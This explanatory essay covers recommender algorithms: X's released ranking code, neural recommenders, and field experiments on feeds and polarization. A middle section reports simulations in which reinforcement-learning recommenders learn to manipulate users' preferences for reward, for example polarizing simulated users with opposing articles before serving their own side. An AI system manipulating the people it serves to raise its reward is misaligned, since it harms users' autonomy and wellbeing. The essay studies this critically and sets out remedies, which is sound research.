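*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, reports that the August release contains code for training Phoenix but not the parameters of the model that X runs. According to the guide, the release also omits the live index of posts, the method for building each user's history, the advertising auction and several safety thresholds, which X had replaced with the number 9.99. Bell (2026) likewise reports in *Engadget* that X held back advertising code, systems outside For You and details that could help people game the ranking.

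An outsider can use the published weights to calculate the score for any set of predictions, but would need the trained model and the users' histories to work out the predictions themselves. They can see that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but cannot tell whether Phoenix gives one politician's posts a higher chance of a reply than another's.

According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix themselves before the release. This is evidence that the code works, but a model trained on other data can make quite different predictions. Some settings also depend on which experimental group a user is in, so the published values may not apply to everyone.

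The missing part matters because a ranking can have a political slant that doesn't appear in any weight. An expert quoted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of likes, replies and reposts by provoking people. A model trained on those reactions would learn to predict a strong response to such posts and rank them highly, even if Musk never told anyone to favour them. The mechanism is plausible, and nothing in the formula rules it out. But the expert was writing in January, before X published the heavy penalties for mutes and reports, which push down posts that annoy the people who see them. Only measurements of real feeds can show which effect is larger.

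### When a neural network takes over more of the work

In older recommenders, engineers designed the features, such as how often a user had liked a certain author's posts, and the model learned how much each one mattered. In its May guide, X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The transformer now finds its own patterns in the sequence of a user's actions.

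This makes the predictions harder to explain. An engineer could once point to a feature showing that a post ranked highly because the user had liked six others by the same author. A transformer may have learned the same pattern, but no line of code contains it. The goal is still easy to find, because X kept the weighted sum. X also kept hand-set discounts for posts from strangers and for repeated authors, so people still make more of the decisions than the guide's claim might suggest.

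*OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that uses one network instead of separate stages for gathering and ranking videos. The network takes in a user's history and generates a list of videos, much as a language model generates a sentence. Kuaishou's engineers also replaced the hand-tuned weights for combining predicted actions with a second network, which produces a single preference score and can weigh likes, comments and viewing time differently for each user. They then trained the main network to recommend videos that score well.

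Such a system has no number that an engineer can look up to see how much a reply is worth. An engineer at X who wants more conversation can raise one weight and see the effect on the next batch of posts, while an engineer at Kuaishou would have to change what the networks learn from and retrain them. Outsiders would also learn much less from a published configuration file.

Kuaishou's staff still set the software's goals. They picked the actions that the preference score is trained on, and they judged the result partly by how long people stayed. When the report came out, OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests to Kuaishou's two main apps, and it had increased time spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%. Companies of this size work hard for gains this small. It is a separate question whether a network trained this way might also learn to change what its users want.

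### How much attention passes through recommenders

A recommender can steer only the attention that passes through it, which is now most of the attention people give the largest apps. Figures for Facebook and Instagram come from an antitrust case in which the US government accused their owner, Meta, of holding an illegal monopoly. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends.

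Short videos called Reels have taken much of the rest. An algorithm chooses them from people the viewer has not befriended or followed. Americans spend most of their Instagram time on Reels. On TikTok, more than 70% of time goes to the For You feed.

The figures for friends' content do not directly measure how much of people's time goes to content the recommender selected. Some of the other 83% of Facebook time goes to accounts and groups that users chose themselves. But the feed also ranks friends' posts, so the algorithm may affect which friends people see during the ten minutes an hour they spend on friends' content. These figures are also shares of time inside an app, and do not measure how much of the day a person spends there.

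The numbers for Facebook and Instagram also came from Meta's own exhibits, and a low share for friends' posts helped Meta argue that it competes with TikTok and YouTube, whose users mostly watch videos from strangers. The judge accepted the figures after a six-week trial. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the shift from friends' posts to suggested videos was part of his reason for ruling in Meta's favour on 18 November 2025.

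According to the court, the shift also had causes outside the ranking code. The share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% by 2024, and faster, cheaper mobile data let them watch video anywhere. Many also found that they preferred a group chat with close friends to announcing things to a thousand acquaintances. Friends still talk to each other, but more of that talk happens in private messages, where no feed ranks it. They often send each other videos there that a recommender first showed to one of them.

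## Whether a recommender gains by changing its users

A recommender can earn more clicks by learning what its users like, or by changing their tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the second idea to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks would change what people like as well as cater to it: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He added that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably. The blogger zachfreitasgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called Russell's claim bold and surprising.

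Russell's conclusion doesn't hold for every system that ranks by clicks. X's formula, for instance, scores a post by what the viewer is likely to do with that post, so making the viewer click more next month doesn't raise the post's score. His conclusion holds only if a recommender's training rewards it for later clicks and its recommendations change people enough that the later gain outweighs any clicks it loses at the start.

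### Reward, state and horizon

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to build systems that get credit for later clicks. They train a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number given after each recommendation, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The horizon is how many steps ahead the program counts rewards. Engineers usually add a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a click on the next item counts 90% as much as a click now, and a click on the item after that counts 81% as much. At 0, only the present item counts, and researchers call such a system myopic.

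The program bases each choice on the state, which is its record of the user so far. This record can leave out a lot. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photos. The program has the same state for both, although only the first is likely to want an article about federal politics next.

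Suppose an app offers neutral and sensational items. The recommender earns an average reward of 0.6 per step from showing a casual user neutral items and 0.5 from showing sensational ones. But each sensational item has a 0.5 chance of making the user permanently "hooked", after which sensational items yield 0.9 per step.

A myopic system picks neutral items, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the user stays casual. At a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of neutral items is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 and so on, which adds up to 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.0. A hooked user is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.0. If V is the value of showing sensational items to a casual user, then

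V = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 9.0 + 0.5 × V)

because the system collects 0.5 now, and at the next step it has either a hooked user or the same casual one. Solving this gives a V of about 8.3, so the sensational items win easily.

| Discount factor | Value of neutral items | Value of sensational items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 6.00 | 8.27 |

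The choice changes at a discount factor of 0.4, which is not much foresight, since a reward three steps away counts for only 6% of its full value. Without anyone programming in the idea that users can get hooked, the system can learn by trial and error that showing sensational items now tends to be followed by more clicks later.

The low threshold depends on how easily people become hooked. If only one sensational item in a hundred hooked someone, sensational items would not become the better choice until the discount factor reached about 0.97, so at 0.9 the system would still do better with neutral ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise argues more generally that a system will often have an incentive to change people if it can influence them easily, but probably won't if it barely affects them.

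Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their simplest model, a user has two possible sets of preferences, and one action is certain to move the user permanently from the first to the second. If the system can get more reward per step in the long run after the move than it could without it, the best plan over a long enough horizon always includes the move. This holds whatever the preferences are about.

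### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

An incentive can exist without any program acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a program would not learn the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited training. They asked whether changing the training method could lead a program to act on a hidden incentive while its stated goal stayed the same.

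One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but earns it a full point in the next round. A myopic program should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from its present reward, but those that happened to cooperate had often cooperated in the previous round too, so they scored better and were copied more often.

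They also simulated a news recommender. Putting a topic at the top of the page always increases users' interest in it, and people use the service more if they like the top story. Recommenders trained with copying predicted clicks more accurately, but they also changed their users' interests faster and further. The user base usually collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. When recommenders were equally accurate, copying led to larger shifts only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. The simulation shows that a training method can increase a shift that is already possible, but not that real readers would respond this way, because Krueger and colleagues built the users' responses into it.

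Kasirzadeh and Evans call the danger "user tampering" and ask whether a standard method, Q-learning, would learn to do it. Their recommender makes 30 political recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation also assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75.

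This means the recommender can get more clicks by annoying people. Suppose ten right-wing articles were enough to take the strong left user to the cap. Those ten would get about one click, and 20 left-wing articles after them would get 15, for a total of about 16. Showing 30 left-wing articles instead would get 12.

The program learned such a strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them. It also used the strategy on new users whose tastes differed from those of the users in training.

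A crude alternative earned similar rewards in the same simulation. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the manipulative strategy even though another was nearly as good. It is also mildly good news, since a company in that position could give up the manipulation while losing little reward. They deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning, which provably finds the best strategy if it trains for long enough. The deep-learning versions suited to large platforms have no such guarantee and might not find it.

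Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who choose items according to their tastes, but whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to keep offering. Users with particular tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement from them.

The researchers then scored each recommender's choices separately against the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. Higher scores are better.

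| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. It had moved almost everyone to the same small region of possible tastes. The myopic recommender pushed people in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon doesn't fully prevent preference shifts.

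Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate people. They based their model of how users change on an economic theory about how people choose their own preferences, and they could not guarantee that real people would behave the same way.

More recent simulations replace such equations with language models that simulate users. In a *SimUSER* (2025) test, 50 simulated users scrolled through recommendations of only action and horror films. Their ratings of those genres rose, especially after more than 20 pages. This resembles the known human tendency to like what is familiar, but the language model may be reproducing patterns in its training text about people, and *SimUSER* calls for further validation.

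### When looking further ahead helps users

A longer horizon can increase a recommender's incentive to manipulate users, but it can also reduce it. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but disappoints people, so they click less later. A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks recommends it anyway, while one with a longer horizon takes the loss of trust into account. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

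The same can happen with the invented app. Suppose each item gives a hooked user a 10% chance of deleting the app in disgust. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of starting with sensational items drops from 8.3 to 4.8, less than the 6.0 from neutral ones. A company that measures only the day's clicks wouldn't notice the problem until people had left.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is safe in every case. A longer horizon gives a system more time to influence users in slower ways and to benefit from doing so. It also lets the system account for downsides that appear only later, but only if they reduce its reward. If hooked users become miserable but keep scrolling, a longer horizon doesn't help them.

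Users may also resist. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who use a platform less when they notice their opinions drifting. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), people sometimes ignore a recommendation on purpose to avoid a large shift in their opinions, and in some conditions this leaves them better off even though they consume less. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users with fixed preferences who adjust their behaviour to steer the algorithm, for example by skipping a tempting video because watching it would bring ten more.

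These are still models, and people can only resist a shift they notice. But the models show how much the earlier simulations depended on passive users. In the invented app, a user who refused every second sensational item would become hooked more slowly, and the app would lose reward in the meantime.

### How far ahead real recommenders look

Reinforcement learning is hard to run on a large platform. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) give reasons from their experience at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. The method needs a lot of data and must choose among an extremely large number of items, and a reward that works for the home feed may not suit search. Return visits are also a poor training signal, because they come late and it's hard to tell which recommendation caused them. Difficulties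 like these help explain why many rankers still mainly predict what the user will do next.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning system at Kuaishou, the Chinese video company. The system tries to minimise the total time between a user's sessions, so that people open the app more often. Kuaishou launched it fully, and the company's engineers report lasting gains in retention and daily users. *AURO* (2023) describes a live test of another retention system on a short-video platform. That system was the only method in the comparison that increased the time people spent in the app.

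Pinterest found a way to reward later behaviour without relying on reinforcement learning. Its engineers looked at people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The engineers looked for earlier behaviour that predicted this change. Saving images and following long trails of related ones, which they call a "rabbit hole", predicted it, while skimming lots of different things did not.

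Pinterest's ranking models now give a recommendation credit for what the user does later in the same session, such as saving or downloading other images, with less credit for actions further along. Wang and colleagues report that this increased engagement and retention in A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Pinterest uses the approach in the home feed, related images, search and notifications.

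This is quite close to the invented app, because Pinterest also wants to turn occasional users into frequent ones. But a person may come back more often because the feed has got better at finding kitchen designs she already liked. Engagement and retention figures don't show whether this happened or her tastes changed. Pinterest's analysis also gives some reason for optimism, since a system that rewards saves and penalises images people abandon within a second is less likely to fill up with clickbait.

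A/B tests can select for long-term effects even when each ranker is myopic. If a company tries several versions for a month and keeps the one with the best retention, it may select a version that happens to change users' habits. The copying in Krueger and colleagues' experiments worked in much the same way. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because companies can't try thousands of versions on the public, and a test that ends after a week will miss slower changes in taste.

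### The missing evidence from deployed systems

No published research appears to show that a deployed recommender learned to change its users' tastes because this increased its reward. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative preference influence in practice had "yet to be measured". The papers on retention systems at Kuaishou and Pinterest show that companies have built recommenders with a suitable horizon, but the papers do not measure whether users' tastes changed.

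Public accounts sometimes go beyond the evidence. A news item from CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, said the 2022 study had revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate their users' preferences, beliefs and moods. Both the systems and the users in that study were simulated.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform's campaign to promote social good backfired by making the platform more engaging. The recommender learned from how people responded, which made the change in engagement outlast the campaign. But the paper also suggests that campaigns of this kind can uncover preferences people already have. If that happened here, the recommender got better at serving existing tastes and did not need to create new ones.

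The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely have the data to look for the effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes different choices from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, but a platform could randomly assign people to a myopic or a long-horizon version for several months, then give everyone the same varied feed and compare what they choose. A lasting difference would establish a preference shift. To show that the incentive was responsible, researchers would also need evidence that the recommender made its choices because the shift increased its reward.

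### Ways to remove the incentive

Engineers could keep their systems myopic, but they would lose the benefits of planning, and clickbait would still be profitable. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different group of users after every step, so that it could not benefit from having changed the previous group. This largely worked in their simple games but failed in their news recommender.

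Another method is to penalise preference shifts during training. In the 2022 simulation, the penalty kept users' tastes much closer to where they started, or to where a random feed would have led them. It also cut the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Large platforms work hard for gains of about 1%, so none is likely to accept a loss that large voluntarily. The loss might be smaller with real users, because they may be harder to manipulate and the system would then gain less by manipulating them.

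Calculating the penalty requires an estimate of how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how those users would respond to new recommenders. The network ranked the recommenders correctly, and a system trained entirely on its predictions did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. This is promising because platforms already have such records. With real people, however, nobody could check the predicted preferences against the true ones.

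Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest removing the reward for a shift instead of penalising the shift. Their method scores an action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would under some default action. In the invented app, with neutral items as the default, the system would value sensational items as if the user stayed casual forever. Sensational items would then be worth 0.5 per step, or 5.0 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, so the system would choose neutral items, which are worth 6.0.

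A system trained this way could still change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that preferences are "stable", meaning unlikely to change for the worse unless something deliberately pushes them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. They also show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot in general identify the quantities their method needs, so engineers would have to rely on a model of the user.

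A simpler rule would limit the amount of change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift over a period. Where preferences can't be observed, the paper proposes comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. A regulator might find caps easier to explain than a new training objective, but would still have to decide what to measure the change against.

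### Which changes are bad

The invented app seems sinister mainly because of the words "sensational" and "hooked". Suppose the items are bird documentaries instead. Casual viewers find them slightly less engaging than the usual clips, but half the time, watching one starts a lifelong interest. With the same numbers, most people would be glad that the system optimized for the long term.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences but turns him into a believer, after which each one scores 100. A system that maximizes Bob's total score, using his preferences at each moment, will make him a believer if it looks at least three steps ahead. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once he was a believer he would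 want it always to show them.

Giving priority to the earlier Bob doesn't work as a rule for everyone, though it seems sensible. The paper borrows another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant helps him become one, he will hate it. An assistant that followed his original wishes would then encourage him for years to continue a life he can't stand.

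Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a fault in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final preferences | Nothing protects the preferences people had before |
| Initial preferences | People may be unable to change their minds |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on them |
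| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | There may be almost nothing the system is allowed to do |
| Present preferences, one step at a time | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All possible preferences, each at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

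The last objective is the strictest, because it permits influence only when every version of the person would accept the result. A tutor who taught someone to read might meet this condition. In Bob's case the system could do nothing, because his present self would object to any conspiracy theory it showed him.

It's also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed as the neutral baseline in 2022, but random videos would influence people too, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right baseline depends partly on a person's culture. If recommenders have already influenced what that person's friends watch and talk about, the baseline includes some of the influence it is used to measure.

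## What experiments show about a feed's effect on its users

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt found in *An engine not a camera* (2024) that a Google search result loses almost half of its clicks when it drops from first place to second. They asked 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged the results of their everyday searches, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each search, so a consistent difference in clicks must come from the arrangement, not from who was searching or what they were looking for.

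In Google's usual order, the first result got 43% of clicks. It got 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and about 16% when swapped with the third. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. People still paid some attention to content, since Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than the results that replaced it there.

Small changes to a page can therefore matter a lot to a business. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's owner €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison sites down its results while showing its own service in eye-catching boxes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much traffic a rival could lose this way. Suppose 80% of a site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. The experiment suggests that demoting the site while adding boxes and advertisements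 could reduce the clicks it gets from those positions by about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 of the site's traffic, or roughly 30%.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure that covers this case and many others. Performative power is how far a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm:

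P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f is a change the platform could make, u is a user, z(u) is what the user does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do after the change. "dist" is the distance between the two, and E averages over chance events. The platform's power is the largest average distance across users that any such change could produce.

Suppose three people each watch 20 minutes of cookery videos a day. Under ranking A, each would watch 22 minutes. Under ranking B, one would watch 30 minutes, one would watch 10, and one would still watch 20. Each person's viewing would change by an average of 2 minutes under A and 6.7 under B. If these are the only rankings the app can use, its performative power over cookery viewing is the larger figure, 6.7 minutes. But B leaves the group's average at 20 minutes, so an experiment that compared only averages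 would find no effect. The size of an average effect therefore gives only a minimum for performative power.

Like control, performative power is specific to an outcome, so a platform can have a lot of it over clicks and hardly any over votes. The measure also counts every change, including those nobody wanted. A platform that could disrupt people's habits without being able to predict the result would have great performative power but little control.

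Hardt and colleagues also prove that a company with low performative power gains little by trying to steer its users rather than predicting them as they are. Competition can remove a company's power. In their model, two services that are perfect substitutes can both end up with none, because users can go elsewhere.

Investigators can estimate the measure without seeing the platform's code. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in a later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), that investigators can use it to study either what a platform could do or the effect of something it has already done. Existing studies of how position affects clicks can provide a lower bound for the measure. In one search-advertising market, moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added about one click for every 208 showings (0.0048 per showing), a 21% increase over the second slot's usual rate.

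Hardt and colleagues get a figure for the whole platform from such a study by assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person does. The assumption is reasonable for advertisements but much less so for political opinions, which people discuss with each other.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In late 2020, academics worked with Meta to run several large experiments on American Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, describes one that replaced some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one. These users used both platforms much less. Their time on Facebook fell by 21%, according to the blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, whose author had guessed 8%.

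The chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Tech Policy Press took this as a sign that chronological feeds may not improve social media. Guess and colleagues found no detectable change in users' polarization or political attitudes.

In a second experiment, on 23,000 Facebook users, a random subset saw no reshared posts for three months. This also left key attitudes unchanged, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* covers these papers and one in *Nature* by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues. Nyhan's team reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and also found no effect on polarization.

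A chronological feed changes several things at once, so its effects could cancel out. If someone spends a fifth less time on Facebook but a larger share of the posts they see are political, they may see about as many political posts as before.

Around the election, Meta had temporary emergency measures in place, meant to limit harmful posts. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures affected the experiment's results, because the usual feed it tested was not Facebook's everyday feed. The objection is strongest against the finding on untrustworthy sources, since the measures targeted such posts. It is weaker against the finding on attitudes, though the everyday algorithm might have had more effect on them. The other two experiments can't settle this because they ran in the same months.

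### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took something away from people who were already used to an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite change in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so some of them switched the algorithm on, while some of the others switched it off.

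| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Viewed Ukraine's President Zelensky negatively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

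Turning on the algorithm raised support for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. Only 580 people made this switch, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, these users moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.

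Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Support for Republican priorities rose by 0.9 points, a change that chance could easily produce. This part of the experiment had about three times as many people, so its result is more precise. The plausible range, calculated from the published statistics, is about −1 to 3 points, which excludes a fall near 4.7.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly through the accounts people follow. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts and political activists. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7% respectively. Some people who switched the algorithm on then followed the conservative activists it had shown them.

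Following an account also affects the chronological feed, so the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had kept the chronological feed. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had probably followed conservative accounts already, so they kept seeing many of the same posts after switching it off.

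The same explanation fits a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether and became less politically polarized. They lost posts from accounts they followed as well as the algorithm's suggestions.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports another experiment, which tested whether following someone can change opinions. During the 2024 elections, researchers used quizzes with rewards to get young American adults to follow five video creators matched to their interests. Those who followed progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved left on policy. A comparison group followed non-political creators, which helped to separate the effect of the content from the effect of spending more time online. The result supports the second half of the explanation for X, that follows change opinions, but the experiment didn't test whether an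 algorithm causes the follows.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in personality. Someone who bothers to change a default setting may react differently to unfamiliar posts.

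Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. On an index combining the two, the effect was −0.004 standard deviations for switching it on and 0.002 for switching it off. The shift in opinions on policy and current events came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

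### Ranking posts to reduce hostility

Affective polarization did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 X users for ten days before the 2024 US election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title). For the last seven days, a browser extension rearranged some participants' feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. These made up about a tenth of the posts people saw.

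In one experiment, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, these people rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds were unchanged. In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts, and ratings fell by 2.5 degrees. Both estimates are uncertain, and the range for the first is about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

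People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. A browser extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, using one of five rankers. Several of the rankers used bridging, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value, or posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity.

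| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No significant change |
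| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | No significant change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

Taken together, the five rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of growth.

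The evidence for bridging alone is modest. Moving constructive posts up had no significant effect unless the ranker also moved hostile ones down, and the difference between those two versions could be due to chance. The pooled result was only just statistically significant, and Stray and colleagues had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. If a treatment does nothing, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The result is more believable because all five estimates were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar.

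The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. A company might therefore lose very little engagement by adopting such a ranker.

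Liu and colleagues tested YouTube recommendations and gave their main finding in the title of their 2025 *PNAS* paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. A filter bubble is a selection that shows people mostly what they already agree with. Stray and colleagues class this work with experiments on simulated platforms, whose results may not apply to ordinary use. The finding is evidence against a rapid change of opinion, but we can infer little from it about someone who watches such videos every evening for years.

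### What these experiments can miss

Most participants had been using the platforms long before the experiments began. If a feed has most of its effect in the first few months, perhaps by influencing whom a 15-year-old decides to follow, a study of adults with old accounts starts too late to measure most of that effect. The asymmetry on X makes this a serious possibility. A platform could test it by randomly assigning new users to different feeds when they sign up, but outsiders would find that very difficult.

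The experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered among millions. Suppose a new feed directly makes each user one degree less hostile, and each person also changes by 0.3 degrees for every degree their friends change on average. If everyone got the new feed, the total change would be 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ..., or about 1.4 degrees. An experiment on scattered users would measure only the direct change of one degree. Friends could also react in the opposite direction, making the total less than one degree. Creators may also adapt to a ranking that applies to everyone, which experiments on individual viewers can't detect.

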